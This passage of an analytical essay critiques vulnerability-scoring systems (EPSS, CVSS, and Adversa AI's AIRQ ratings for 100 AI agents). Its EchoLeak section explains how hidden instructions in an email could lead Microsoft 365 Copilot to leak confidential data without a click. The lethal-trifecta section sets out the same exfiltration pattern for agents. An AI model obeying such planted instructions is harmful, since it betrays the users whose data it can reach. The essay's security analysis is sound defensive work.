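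The researchers then described every flaw with 1,477 variables. Most of these identify the vendor. Others cover the type of weakness, words in the public description, the flaw's age, published exploit code, mentions on Twitter, and whether hacking tools can scan for it. The CVSS answers are also inputs, so EPSS relies on part of the expert judgement it competes with. Another input is whether the flaw appears in the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue kept by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

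The researchers used a machine-learning algorithm to look for patterns linking these variables to later activity. The algorithm builds a sequence of decision trees, each of which reduces the errors of the trees before it. The researchers trained the final model on data from the year to the end of October 2022 and tested its forecasts on data from December. In daily use, the model recalculates every score, so a flaw's probability can rise when someone publishes working exploit code.

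Version 4 of EPSS added data on malware activity and detections on individual computers, which brought the number of flaws with recorded activity to around 12,000 a month, according to Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4*. Empirical Security, which develops the model, scheduled the current version 5 for release on 15 June 2026. Its *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports that version 5 covers more than 318,000 flaws and that the model's score for ranking exploited flaws above others rose from 0.514 to 0.633. A random ranking would score about 0.025, and a perfect ranking would score 1.

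A press release from Empirical Security (2026) also claims that about 1 in 40 published flaws (2.5%) is ever exploited. This is hard to reconcile with the 6.4% that Jacobs and colleagues had already observed by 2022. The 1 in 40 may instead be the share of flaws with recorded exploitation activity in a single 30-day window, since that would explain why a random ranking scores 0.025.

### Coverage and efficiency

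The developers judge a rule for choosing which flaws to fix by two measures. Coverage is the share of exploited flaws that the rule selects, and efficiency is the share of fixed flaws that attackers went on to exploit. A company that fixed every flaw would have perfect coverage but very low efficiency.

Suppose a team had fixed every flaw with an EPSS score of 0.36 or more on 1 December 2022. Jacobs and colleagues report that this rule selects 3.5% of all flaws, with an efficiency of 78.5% and a coverage of 67.8%. Those percentages imply roughly these counts:

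| | Attempts in the next 30 days | No recorded attempt | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Selected for fixing** | 5,280 | 1,440 | 6,720 |
| **Not selected** | 2,500 | 182,810 | 185,310 |
| **Total** | 7,780 | 184,250 | 192,030 |

Efficiency is 5,280 divided by 6,720, and coverage is 5,280 divided by 7,780. Lowering the threshold would catch some of the 2,500 missed flaws but also lead to more wasted fixes. A small company might accept the misses, while a larger one with more staff might choose a lower threshold.

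The developers' published comparisons strongly favour EPSS over CVSS:

| Rule | Test | Share of flaws selected | Coverage | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS 9.1 or above | December 2022 | about 15% | 33.5% | 6.1% |
| EPSS version 3, similar workload | December 2022 | about 15% | 90.4% | 24.1% |
| Listed in the KEV catalogue | December 2022 | 0.5% | 5.9% | 53.2% |
| CVSS 7 or above | Release of version 4 | 50.7% | 74.6% | about 6% |
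| EPSS version 4, similar coverage | Release of version 4 | 6% | roughly 75% | 47% |

The CVSS rule covers 74.6% of exploited flaws but requires a team to fix about half of all flaws. Picking that many at random would catch about half of the exploited ones, so the CVSS rule does only about 1.5 times as well as chance. The EPSS rule reaches similar coverage with less than an eighth as many fixes.

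The 2022 comparison also has a flaw. If two rules select the same number of vulnerabilities from the same list, the one that catches 2.7 times as many exploited vulnerabilities must also be 2.7 times as efficient. In the table, EPSS has 2.7 times the coverage of CVSS but almost four times the efficiency. The CVSS figures probably come from a smaller set of vulnerabilities, perhaps those with a version 3 score, so the exact margin is uncertain. The gap in coverage is still too wide for this difference in sets to explain.

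Heaton, who works at a consultancy, compared similar rules using 400,837 flaws, of which 1,733 were in the KEV catalogue. Fixing flaws with a CVSS score of 9 or more required 54,012 fixes and covered 36.1% of the listed flaws. Using an EPSS threshold of 0.1 required 17,217 fixes and covered 73.7%. The evidence for EPSS is weakened because a KEV listing is one of the model's inputs. If Heaton used current scores, they already partly reflected the listings they were tested against. Nucleus Security's *EPSS Score Is Predictive, but Late* reports that scores often rise only after a flaw enters the catalogue, but the company sells vulnerability-management software and has an interest in showing that EPSS is not enough.

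Efficiency also depends on whose records define "exploited". At a threshold of 0.1, Heaton found an efficiency of 7.4%, while Tenable's *EPSS shows strong performance in predicting exploits*, which summarises a 2024 report by FIRST and the Cyentia Institute, gives about 50%. Much of the difference probably comes from the records, since the KEV catalogue lists 1,733 flaws in total and the sensors log attempts to exploit thousands every month.

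Heaton's counts also show how often CVSS and EPSS disagree. Only 6.7% of the flaws with a CVSS score of 7 or above had an EPSS score of 0.1 or more, and 23% of the flaws that met that EPSS threshold did not have a CVSS score of 7 or above. A team that sorted by severity would have ranked this second group lower, although 107 of its flaws were in the KEV catalogue.

### How well the probabilities have held up

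Coverage and efficiency depend on how EPSS ranks flaws at a chosen threshold, so EPSS can do well on both without being calibrated. *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* (2019), a paper by the system's developers, tested the first version's calibration by grouping its forecasts by size and comparing those in each group with the share of flaws that attackers exploited. The forecasts matched the observed shares fairly well.

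Jacobs and colleagues report a Brier score of 0.0162 for version 3 and call it objectively very low, but low Brier scores are easy to achieve when events are rare. About 4% of flaws had recorded attempts that month, so a forecaster who gave every flaw a 4% chance would have scored about 0.04. EPSS reduced that error by roughly 60%, a real improvement but a smaller one than 0.0162 suggests on a scale from 0 to 1.

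The Brier score also mixes calibration with discrimination. The researchers' plot of forecasts against outcomes is more direct evidence of calibration, and they judged by eye that it was very close to perfect. However, the plot covers a single month and shows little about the smallest probabilities. In the first version, 76% of forecasts were 2% or less. If attackers tried to exploit 0.5% of the flaws with a forecast of 0.1%, the forecast would be wrong by a factor of five, but the error would be almost invisible on an axis that runs to 100%.

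Empirical Security writes in the announcement that version 5 is better calibrated, but gives no calibration figures. Outsiders can download the daily scores but cannot easily repeat the developers' tests. As *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) points out, FIRST does not share the underlying data, the model or its source code.

Calibration also holds only for the kind of activity in the training records. Version 4 counted malware activity that version 3 had missed, which changed how much work a given threshold creates, according to Empirical Security's *EPSS: Effort vs Coverage*. Individual scores can also jump. cvelogic's *CVE-2026-5213* (2026) records one flaw's score rising from 0.04% to 0.71% on 15 June 2026, the planned release date of version 5. The new model is the most likely cause, and the flaw itself may not have become more dangerous.

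EPSS forecasts only future exploitation. NIST's *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2025) proposes combining a flaw's earlier EPSS scores to estimate the probability that someone has already observed its exploitation. If a flaw had a 5% chance of exploitation activity in each of twelve successive 30-day windows, the probability of activity in at least one of them would be 1 − 0.95¹² = 46%. Any error in the EPSS scores carries over into this estimate. The calculation also treats the windows as independent, although attackers may well keep ignoring a flaw they have ignored for eleven months.

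### Scoring attacks on language models

CVSS and similar systems were already widely used when researchers began to ask whether they suited attacks on AI. *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks* (Mansour Bahar and Wazan, December 2024) applied four of them to 56 attacks on language models. The four were CVSS, DREAD, the OWASP Risk Rating and Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), which sorts flaws by factors such as known exploitation and technical impact. There were eight attacks of each of seven types, including prompt injection, attempts to copy a model, and jailbreaks, which get a model to ignore its restrictions.

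Mansour Bahar and Wazan had three AI systems (GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Perplexity AI) rate each attack, then averaged the ratings and reviewed the reasoning. The scores varied little between attacks. They concluded that many of the factors were inadequate for such attacks, especially factors with rigid categories like those in CVSS.

That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The scores could vary little because the systems miss important differences or because the attacks are about equally severe. Averaging three raters' scores also tends to reduce variation. The study tests whether the scores differ, but it has no record of harm or exploitation with which to check their validity.

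The researchers checked their AI raters on nine older software flaws that already had published ratings. The CVSS answers matched exactly for seven of the nine, but the SSVC answers matched for only one. They describe the results as closely aligned, with a few differences that they attribute mainly to changes since the original assessments. Even the CVSS agreement may overstate the raters' accuracy, because the models could have seen the published scores in their training data.

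OWASP, a software security non-profit, has built an AI Vulnerability Scoring System on top of CVSS. Flaws in commercial AI products have also begun to receive CVE identifiers, with both CVSS and EPSS scores.

### EchoLeak

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) is a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant that can read a user's email and documents. An attacker could send an email containing hidden instructions, and Copilot could follow them when it later used the email to answer a question, leaking confidential information without the user clicking on anything. The customer-service mailbox agent is at risk of much the same attack.

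Microsoft gave EchoLeak a CVSS 3.1 score of 9.3, which is critical. The National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which NIST runs, gave it 7.5, which is high. The record kept by GCVE (2025) shows that they disagreed on only two answers:

| | Microsoft | NVD |
|---|---|---|
| Can the harm spread beyond the vulnerable component? | Yes | No |
| Loss of integrity | Low | None |
| Exploitability subscore | 3.9 | 3.9 |
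| Impact subscore | 4.7 | 3.6 |
| **Base score** | **9.3** | **7.5** |

For the NVD's answers, the formula adds the two subscores, so the result is 3.9 + 3.6 = 7.5. When the harm can spread, the formula also multiplies the sum by 1.08, so Microsoft's answers give 1.08 × (3.9 + 4.7) = 9.29, which rounds up to 9.3. If Microsoft had answered that the harm could not spread and kept its other answers, the score would have been 8.2. A company that fixes critical flaws first would fix EchoLeak sooner if it used Microsoft's score than if it used the NVD's.

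The disagreement is understandable because it depends on whether one treats Copilot and the files it can read as a single system, and that boundary is hard to draw for an AI assistant with access to many sources. CISA also changed its SSVC assessment of the flaw's technical impact, from "partial" on 11 June 2025, according to the history in OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), to "total" three days later, according to GCVE.

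EchoLeak's EPSS score has moved much more than its severity score:

| Date | EPSS score | Record |
|---|---|---|
| 13 July 2025 | 0.14% | OpenCVE |
| 16 July 2025 | 0.37% | OpenCVE |
| May 2026 | 11.3% | imfht's *CVE-2025-32711* |
| 17 June 2026 | 3.4% | vuln.today's *CVE-2025-32711* (2026) |
| 16 November 2026 | 7.2% | GCVE |

The score rose about thirtyfold between July 2025 and May 2026, then fell by more than two-thirds around the planned release of version 5. None of these records reports exploitation; CISA's assessment lists it as "none", and OpenCVE shows that the flaw is not in the KEV catalogue. A single flaw can't show whether the forecasts are right, because most flaws with a 7% chance of exploitation activity in a given month should see none. The developers have not published a calibration test for AI products alone.

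Flaws with the same CVSS score can have different EPSS scores. STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-59252* (2025) lists another Copilot flaw with the same CVSS answers and score (9.3) as EchoLeak, but an EPSS score of 0.5%, higher than only about 40% of flaws. EchoLeak's EPSS score is 7.2%, higher than 94% of flaws. The two EPSS scores may come from different versions of EPSS, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

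For a company that uses Copilot, neither number leads to an obvious action. GCVE classifies the product as an exclusively hosted service, so Microsoft has to fix the flaw, and Microsoft's own rating records an official fix. vuln.today nevertheless advised readers to prioritise the flaw within 24 to 48 hours, citing its critical severity and a public demonstration of the attack. The customer can decide how much confidential material an assistant may reach while it also reads mail from strangers, but a score for a flaw that the vendor has already fixed helps little with that decision.

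### What EPSS leaves out

EPSS can score only flaws with a CVE identifier, so it does not cover undisclosed flaws or those that never receive one, as Jacobs and colleagues acknowledge. It probably would not cover the mailbox agent's main weakness, which comes from what the company lets the agent read and do, because there is no single piece of faulty software to list. EPSS might cover a flaw in the email program the agent uses, but it does not forecast attacks that hide instructions in a persuasive complaint.

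The forecasts also depend on what the sensors can detect. The version 3 sensors mostly recognised known patterns of attack on internet-facing devices, so they missed attacks for which nobody had written a pattern. They also could not distinguish criminals from researchers testing for flaws. Such sensors could fail to distinguish an email with planted instructions from any other email. A low score for an AI flaw may therefore mean that attackers have little interest in it, or only that the sensors do not detect their attacks. Version 4's wider range of detections may help, but Empirical Security does not report how well they work for AI products.

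FIRST's *What is EPSS?* warns users never to treat an EPSS score as a risk score, because it covers only the threat, not the organisation's exposure or potential loss. A vulnerability has the same EPSS score at two companies even if one has isolated the affected server and the other keeps customer records on it.

Some products try to fill these gaps by adding local information. Help Net Security's *Microsoft Defender Vulnerability Management gets a smarter exposure score* (2026) describes how Microsoft now combines EPSS with severity, a device's exposure to the internet and its importance to the business in a score from 0 to 100. This score may well produce a better worklist than severity alone, but unlike an EPSS score, it is not a probability. According to the article, scores from the new formula are not comparable with the old ones, and a change in score does not necessarily mean a change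 in security.

FIRST also suggests combining the probabilities across a whole organisation. If a company has 100 flaws, each with a 5% chance of exploitation, the chance that attackers exploit at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ = 99.4%. This assumes that the flaws are independent, and the chance is lower if attackers tend to exploit the same groups of flaws together. EPSS counts attempts against any target, so the 99.4% is the chance that attackers will try to exploit at least one of the 100 flaws anywhere within 30 days. The company's own chance of a breach could be far smaller.

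## The AI Risk Quadrant's scores for 100 AI agents

The AI Risk Quadrant (AIRQ) rates whole AI agents, while EPSS scores individual software flaws. *AI Risk Quadrant for Agent Security* (Neelou, Malenkovich and Polyakov, 2026) scores 100 agents in ten classes, including coding tools, browser agents, voice agents and office assistants. Each agent has separate ratings for attack surface, blast radius and controls, which a formula combines into one score.

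All three authors list the security company Adversa AI among their affiliations. The company tests AI agents by attacking them and sells software that protects them in use, so it gains if buyers conclude that agents are badly defended. But its press release, *AIRQ* (2026), presents the scheme as the first independent rating of agent security. Contributors include people from Cisco, CrowdStrike, NIST and OWASP. Two contributors, Bill Stout and Ken Huang, also appear in the release as industry experts who praise the method. The rules are public, though, so readers can check much of the work.

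### How an agent gets its ratings

Adversa AI uses a pipeline of AI systems for most of the scoring. The pipeline collects vendor documents, vulnerability records and published research on each agent, builds a profile from them and computes the scores. Two AI reviewers, one acting as an architect and the other as an analyst, then check every score against the evidence. People look at whatever the reviewers flag and approve the final list.

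The AI Risk Quadrant (AIRQ) scores agents without attacking them. The project's home page, Adversa AI's *AI Risk Quadrant for Agent Security*, states that AIRQ is not a penetration test or a hands-on audit, although the headline of SecurityWeek's *Security of 100 AI Agents Tested and Ranked* could suggest that it is.

The attack surface has ten factors, and each gets a base rating from 0 (the factor is absent from the agent) to 4 (trivially exploitable). The table shows each factor's weight and the evidence-adjusted ratings for two very different agents. OpenClaw, described in Adversa AI's *OpenClaw Agent Security Risks*, runs on its owner's computer, executes commands there and takes instructions through messaging apps. Claude is Anthropic's chat assistant, which can search the web and connect to services such as Gmail and Slack. Its ratings come from Adversa AI's *Claude Agent Security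 Risks*.

| Attack-surface factor | Weight | OpenClaw | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| User input | 12% | 5 | 2 |
| External data, such as emails and web pages | 14% | 4 | 2 |
| Memory | 10% | 5 | 2 |
| Reasoning | 8% | 3 | 2 |
| Planning | 8% | 3 | 2 |
| Tool execution | 15% | 5 | 2 |
| Orchestration of workflows | 10% | 4 | 1 |
| Communication with other agents | 8% | 4 | 2 |
| Output processing | 7% | 4 | 2 |
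| Configuration | 8% | 5 | 2 |
| **Weighted average, rescaled to 10** | | **8.58** | **3.80** |

Some of OpenClaw's ratings exceed 4 because of the evidence penalty. The pipeline adds 0.5 to a factor if someone has described an attack without demonstrating it on the agent, 1 if researchers have demonstrated it, and 1.5 if the agent has a published vulnerability with a CVSS score below 7. It adds 2 for a CVSS score of 7 or more, a real incident or an attack that needs no click. The adjusted rating cannot exceed 5. Either of EchoLeak's two CVSS scores would therefore add 2 points.

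These penalties apply whenever an attack exists, regardless of how often it works. Adversa AI's *Cursor Agent Security Risks*, a profile of an AI code editor, cites a study in which up to 84% of attempts to make the agent run commands succeeded. A laboratory attack that worked 5% of the time would receive the same penalty. The method also doesn't reduce the penalty for a flaw that has been fixed. The profile lists eight vulnerabilities in Cursor, all patched, but still cites several as reasons for a rating of 5.

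Agents that many researchers examine will tend to collect penalties. Neelou and his co-authors recognise this and tell readers to treat a clean record as "unexamined, not safe".

### The lethal trifecta

Claude's published attack surface score is 4.8, rather than the 3.80 in the table, because a minimum score applies to agents with the "lethal trifecta". Simon Willison, a software developer, described this combination in June 2025. An agent has the trifecta if it reads content from outsiders, can see private data and can send information out. An attacker could use a single document to instruct such an agent to find confidential information and send it out. The customer-service mailbox agent has all three capabilities because it reads strangers' emails, looks up old correspondence and sends replies.

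Adversa AI gives every such agent an attack surface score of at least 4.8, whatever its controls. This minimum corrects for the way several low ratings can hide a dangerous combination in a weighted average, but it also gives very different agents the same score.

### Blast radius and controls

Blast radius is a weighted average of six ratings from 0 to 4, again rescaled to a maximum of 10. Code execution and network access count for 20% each. File access, credentials, autonomous action, and the ability to deploy software or change infrastructure count for 15% each. OpenClaw has the highest rating on five of the six and scores 9.25, while Claude scores 3.

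No factor measures how much private data an agent can read or how sensitive that data is. Restricting the mailbox agent to the current thread might therefore leave all six ratings unchanged, even though an attacker could then steal much less.

The five controls each get 0 to 3 points, for a maximum of 15:

| Control | What earns points | OpenClaw | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input guardrails | Filtering content before the agent processes it | 0 | 1 |
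| Execution isolation | Limiting where the agent runs and what it can reach | 0 | 2 |
| Action controls | Requiring permission or approval for actions | 1 | 1 |
| Output guardrails | Checking what leaves the agent | 0 | 1 |
| Monitoring | Logging, detection and response | 0 | 2 |
| **Total** | | **1** | **7** |

Only default settings count toward an agent's score. OpenClaw has an optional sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach, but the sandbox earns no points because it is off by default. The rules also sensibly limit an agent to 1 point for action controls if a user can switch off approval prompts in one step. Cursor has such a switch and gets 1 point.

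### The formula

With A for attack surface, B for blast radius and D for controls, the composite score is:

AIRQ score = B × (A × D/7 + 5) / (A + 5)

The fraction equals 1 when D is 7, which Adversa AI regards as adequate defence, so the score equals the blast radius. When D is below 7, the fraction is less than 1, and a larger attack surface reduces it further. When D is above 7, a larger attack surface increases the score. Higher scores are meant to be better. A score of 6 or more is "Minimal Risk", 5 to 6 is "Low Risk", 4 to 5 is "Medium Risk", 3 to 4 is "High Risk" and anything below 3 is "Critical Risk".

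Suppose two agents both have an attack surface of 7 and 3 points for controls. The fraction is (7 × 3/7 + 5) / (7 + 5) = 8/12, or about 0.67. If the first agent has a blast radius of 8, it scores 5.33 and is labeled "Low Risk". If the second has a blast radius of 2, it scores 1.33 and is labeled "Critical Risk", even though it can do less damage than the first.

The published scores contain the same reversal. The next table adds Cursor, Claude Code and NemoClaw, the last two from Adversa AI's *Claude Code Agent Security Risks* and *NVIDIA NemoClaw Agent Security Risks*. Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, and NemoClaw is NVIDIA's sandboxed version of OpenClaw.

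| Agent | Attack surface | Blast radius | Controls | AIRQ score | Band in the method | Badge on the profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 8.58 | 9.25 | 1 | 4.24 | Medium | High |
| Cursor | 8.29 | 5.88 | 4 | 4.31 | Medium | High |
| NemoClaw | 8.18 | 5.88 | 4 | 4.32 | Medium | High |
| Claude Code | 7.96 | 6.75 | 3 | 4.38 | Medium | High |
| Claude | 4.80 | 3.00 | 7 | 3.00 | High | Critical |

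Claude is the least exposed of the five, can do the least damage and has the most controls, yet it has the worst score and the worst badge. The badges are also one band more severe than the method's own table. The profiles' written comments, which place OpenClaw in "the critical band" and describe Claude's overall risk as "moderate", match neither the scores nor the badges. They are closer to what the three separate ratings suggest.

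The other four scores lie within 0.14 of one another, although OpenClaw has almost no controls and a much larger blast radius than Cursor. A buyer who saw only the scores could reasonably think these agents were interchangeable.

### Risk appetite

Adversa AI answers this objection by saying that the score expresses "AI Risk Appetite", not risk alone. The term means how much capability an organisation can adopt when an agent's defences match its exposure. Adversa AI states in its method that the score penalises reduced capability even when the controls are in place. On this reading, the agent with a blast radius of 8 scores higher because it can do more for its owner. A buyer choosing between two well-defended agents might well prefer the more capable one, so it makes some sense for the score to reward capability.

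But blast radius is a poor measure of useful capability. It rates what an attacker could do with the agent, including through permissions the agent never needs for its work. If a company mistakenly gave the mailbox agent its cloud passwords, the agent's blast radius and AIRQ score would rise, but it would not answer customers any better.

The names of the bands are also hard to reconcile with an appetite score. When D is 7, an agent with a blast radius of 8 also has an AIRQ score of 8, but the method labels the blast radius "Critical Risk" and the AIRQ score "Minimal Risk". An agent with a blast radius of 1 cannot score above 1.76, even with all 15 control points and the largest possible attack surface, so the method always labels its AIRQ score "Critical Risk". Yet the method's example of near-minimum risk is a code-completion tool that cannot run commands, write files or use the web. Such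 a tool would probably have a blast radius close to 1.

Adding routes of attack can also improve an agent's label. An agent with a blast radius of 4 and 10 control points scores 4.64 ("Medium Risk") if its attack surface is 3, and 5.10 ("Low Risk") if its attack surface is 9. It might be defensible for an appetite score to be higher when an agent handles more kinds of input, but nothing in the formula supports calling that agent lower risk.

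Risk appetite normally belongs to an organisation, as in NIST's definition of acceptable risk. A hospital and a games studio could accept different amounts of risk from the same agent, but AIRQ gives both the same number. Relabelling the bands on a scale from "poor balance" to "good balance" would remove the contradiction, but the score would no longer help a company decide whether to accept the risk.

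Neelou and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can score low and still be in a well-defended quadrant. The quadrants use only attack surface and controls, and their report describes the quadrant containing Claude as the lowest-risk profile of the four. The quadrants are therefore a better guide to risk than the composite score, which also has the usual problems of arithmetic on ranks.

### What a control point is worth

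The formula uses only the sum of the control points, so a point for monitoring counts the same as a point for isolation. But isolation can stop a hijacked agent from reaching a password file, while monitoring may only record the access. For the agent with an attack surface of 7, a blast radius of 8 and 3 control points, one more point for monitoring raises the score from 5.33 to 6.00 and changes the label to "Minimal Risk".

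Isolation can do worse than that, because the blast-radius ratings already account for it. Code execution gets a 3 if the agent has a full shell and a 1 if it can run code only in a sandbox. If the company adds a sandbox instead of better monitoring, the agent gains the same control point, but its blast radius falls from 8 to 7. Its score is then 5.25, slightly lower than before the change.

NemoClaw wraps OpenClaw in a sandbox that restricts file access and blocks outgoing network traffic by default. The blast radius falls from 9.25 to 5.88 and the control points rise from 1 to 4, both of which should mean less risk, but the composite score only moves from 4.24 to 4.32. If the blast radius had stayed at 9.25, NemoClaw's composite score would have been 6.79.

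The mailbox team would face the same problem when deciding whether a person should approve each reply. Suppose the agent has an attack surface of 4.8, a blast radius of 3.25 and 4 control points, for a score of 2.57. Requiring approval might lower the agent's rating for autonomous action from 4 to 2 and add 2 control points. The blast radius would then fall to 2.5, but the score would also fall, to 2.33, so a team trying to raise its AIRQ score would leave the approvals out.

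The report's own findings are evidence against giving monitoring equal credit. Neelou and colleagues classify 37% of the agents as good at logging but poor on the other four controls, and describe these agents' audit functions as a forensic asset, "not a control". They also judge that 38% of agents complete irreversible actions before any monitoring could plausibly react.

### Conflicting rules on vendor documents

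AIRQ limits how many points a control can earn on weak evidence. According to the main table of limits, a control can earn up to 3 points if it is publicly verifiable, for example through published tests or open source code. It can earn up to 2 if vendor documentation describes it in technical detail, and up to 1 if it is inferred from the agent's architecture. A control with no evidence gets 0.

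Under that table, a vendor could earn 2 points for each of the five controls through its own documents, without any outside test. That makes 10 out of 15, which is above the "adequate" threshold of 7 and also qualifies for the best band for controls. (Adversa AI describes 7 as the point at which more controls are present than absent, but it is slightly less than half of 15.)

Two other passages in the method set a lower maximum of 1 point. Under the first, a vendor claiming "advanced input filtering" cannot get more than 1 without open code or published figures on how well the filter resists injection. This could refer only to claims with no technical detail. Under the second, closed-source agents with strong but unverifiable controls cannot score above 1 "by design". That is harder to reconcile with the next item in the same list, which repeats that vendor documentation can earn 2.

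An agent might reach the well-defended quadrants on documentation alone if the cap is 2, but not if it is 1, because documents could then earn at most 5 points in total. The profiles suggest that the pipeline uses a cap of 2. Cursor, for example, gets 2 points for isolation, and the only sources cited beside that rating are two pages of the vendor's own documentation.

These scores are asserted control strengths, although the caps make them more cautious than most. Neelou and colleagues concede that counting controls "rewards the agent that documents the most", which may not be the one that stops the most attacks. They advise buyers to ask for test results that show a control blocking attacks. A rating based on documents cannot replace such results, because several published defences have failed when researchers retested them with adaptive attacks.

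### The 11% and the 83%

The best-known result is that only 11% of the agents are "Fortified Leaders", which are both capable (an attack surface of at least 5) and well defended (at least 7 control points).

| Quadrant | Attack surface | Controls | Share of agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fortified Leaders | 5 or more | 7 or more | 11% |
| Tight Operators | Below 5 | 7 or more | 33% |
| Exposed Giants | 5 or more | Below 7 | 40% |
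| Humble Providers | Below 5 | Below 7 | 16% |

Capability here means attack surface, so an agent counts as capable if attackers have many ways to reach it. The result also depends heavily on the boundary, which is set at 5. Neelou and colleagues found the lethal trifecta in 98 of the 100 agents, and the minimum rule gives all 98 an attack surface score of at least 4.8. But 49 agents score below 5, so at least 47 of them must score between 4.8 and 5.

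If the boundary were 4.8, at least 31 of the 33 Tight Operators would become Fortified Leaders, and the share of agents rated capable and well defended would rise from 11% to at least 42%. A difference of 0.2 on a scale built from judgements is a weak basis for separating those two results. Adversa AI derives the boundary of 5 from the trifecta minimum, reasoning that an agent above it has meaningful exposure beyond the trifecta. It says it did not choose the boundaries to produce a particular spread, and there is no reason to doubt that. The report mentions that several infrastructure tools miss the top quadrant "on a technicality", but it doesn't say how many agents do.

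According to the press release, the 98% of agents with the trifecta "ship critically vulnerable". But the trifecta is a set of capabilities, and having it does not mean that an attack will succeed. AIRQ's own label for an attack surface score of 4.8 is "Medium Risk".

Another prominent figure is that 83% of claimed defences are not publicly verifiable. Of the control points that the pipeline awarded, 17% had support such as published research, inspectable code or a documented certification, and the other 83% came from weaker evidence. In Help Net Security's *Only 11% of production agents pass the AI agent security bar* (2026), Neelou explained that independent verification means evidence from public sources, as opposed to confidential vendor documents. So the 83% does not mean that anyone tested the defences and found them missing or ineffective, and some may work very well.

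The report's short summary overstates the case by saying that these defences "rest on no public evidence", because the pipeline uses public sources, including vendors' published manuals. The report also lists isolation among the least verifiable controls, but the method assigns high confidence to its isolation ratings because architecture is easy to verify. Both statements could be true only if "verifiable" means something different in each.

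The 83% is still useful to a buyer as a finding about disclosure. If most vendors publish little proof that their controls work, the mailbox team should expect to run its own tests or ask the vendor for results under a confidentiality agreement.

### Tool execution and the 76%

Neelou and colleagues report that tool execution alone explains 76% of the variance in blast radius, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.87. Blast radius is itself an AIRQ rating, so the statistic measures how closely tool execution tracks that rating. It doesn't show that attackers do more damage when they compromise agents that run tools, because no observed damage goes into the calculation. They state that every percentage and ratio in the report is grounded in the data from its 100 assessments.

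The two scores also overlap in what they measure. The method's tool-execution factor covers the ability to run code, the scope of file access and the exposure of credentials. Three of the six blast-radius factors cover the same things and make up half of the blast-radius weight. Adversa AI argues that this isn't double counting, because one score rates how easily an attacker can reach a capability and the other rates how much damage that capability enables. This distinction may justify using both scores in a profile, but it doesn't make the correlation between them evidence about the world outside the scoring method.

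If the six blast-radius ratings varied independently and by equal amounts, the code-execution rating would explain about 24% of the total's variance, because it is part of that total. The rest of the 76% must come from ratings that rise and fall together. Agents with a shell may usually have broad file and network access too, which would be a real pattern in how companies build them. Or the AI pipeline may tend to rate everything else higher once it has found a shell. Either explanation would fit the published figure.

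The claim also differs between publications. The report attributes the 76% to a single question, whether an agent executes tools. Adversa AI's *The AI risk quadrant for agents*, a blog post published the same day, attributes it to that question combined with whether the execution is sandboxed. Adversa AI's *Agent Rankings* also describes the attack surface with a list that names all six blast-radius factors. The profiles use the ten factors in the published method, so this list may just be out of date, but if the analysis used it, the overlap would be even larger.

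### Sandboxing and the 2.6-fold reduction

Neelou and colleagues write that sandboxing cuts residual risk by a factor of roughly 2.6, and isolation in the cloud or in a container by a factor of about 6. Neither the report nor the method defines residual risk or shows the calculation, although these figures sound even more like measured effects. Help Net Security repeated both figures without explaining where they came from.

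The figures most likely compare the ratings of agents that have different levels of isolation. They cannot show how a sandbox affects actual compromises, since the report contains no rates of compromise with and without one. Comparing the ratings would be circular, because the scoring rules give a sandboxed agent more control points and often a lower blast radius. Any measure of risk built from those ratings therefore has to fall when a sandbox is present, just as a smaller permission rating lowers the Cloud Security Alliance's product of ratings. The size of the fall would depend on the weights that Adversa AI chose.

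It is unclear which kind of sandbox cuts risk by a factor of 2.6. The report treats sandboxing as the first step and cloud or container isolation as the stronger one, but the scoring rules give container isolation 2 points and a sandbox enforced by the operating system 3.

Sandboxes probably reduce harm, and the recommendation to require "documented and tested" ones is sensible. But a company should not use the 2.6 ratio of scores in a budget. If it estimated a loss of $260,000 a year from an agent and bought a sandbox expecting the loss to drop to $100,000, it would be treating that ratio as a measurement of how much sandboxes reduce losses.

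A similar problem affects the claim that the way an agent enters a company predicts "compromise risk" more reliably than any property of the underlying model. The evidence for this is that agents that employees install themselves have worse AIRQ ratings. The claim is plausible, because these employees can bypass security reviews, but on actual attacks the report notes only in general terms that confirmed incidents mostly involve connectors, marketplaces and software packages, while the prompt injection attacks were largely carried out in laboratories.

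### How repeatable the ratings are

AIRQ is more open than most security ratings. The weights, formula and caps are public, and each profile gives its factor ratings with references, so anyone can recalculate the scores. The published factors for OpenClaw and Cursor reproduce their totals. Scoring default settings is a good choice because many customers never change them. AIRQ advises companies to score an agent again as they have configured it. The factor lists would make a good set of questions for a vendor, even without the scores.

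The arithmetic is easier to reproduce than the judgements behind it. Adversa AI acknowledges that two raters could give the same agent different base ratings, and calls this variance "bounded but real". It also says the pipeline's base scores are extremely close, though not identical, from one run to the next. It gives no figure for either kind of variation.

A single judgement can change an agent's risk band. The rules give isolation 1 point if someone has demonstrated an escape from it and 2 if it has meaningful limits on access and network traffic. Researchers had escaped from Cursor's sandbox, but its developers had patched the flaw, and the pipeline awarded 2 points. A stricter rater could award 1, which would lower Cursor's AIRQ score from 4.31 to 3.78 and change its band from "Medium Risk" to "High Risk".

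Claude's rating of 2 for user input is also questionable. Its profile cites a demonstrated injection through web links, which should add at least 1 point, so the base rating could be at most 1. That level is for "minimal exposure with strong controls", but the profile describes the model's own trained behaviour as the main defence. Raising the rating to 3 would not change Claude's final attack surface score, because the trifecta minimum would still override the weighted average.

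The stated limits include the choice of agents and the speed at which products change. Adversa AI selected agents to cover every class and warns that adding an obscure one could shift a class average. It considers conclusions about a class robust, but not the ranking of classes. Yet the report's main findings rank the classes, with coding and computer-use agents having the two largest attack surfaces, the two largest blast radii and the two weakest sets of controls. Those two classes may be the riskiest, since agents with a shell on an employee's laptop could obviously do harm, but the exact order deserves the caution that Adversa AI recommends. Adversa AI also notes on its rankings page that comparing agents from different classes can be a category error.

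### Outcome data that would test the scores

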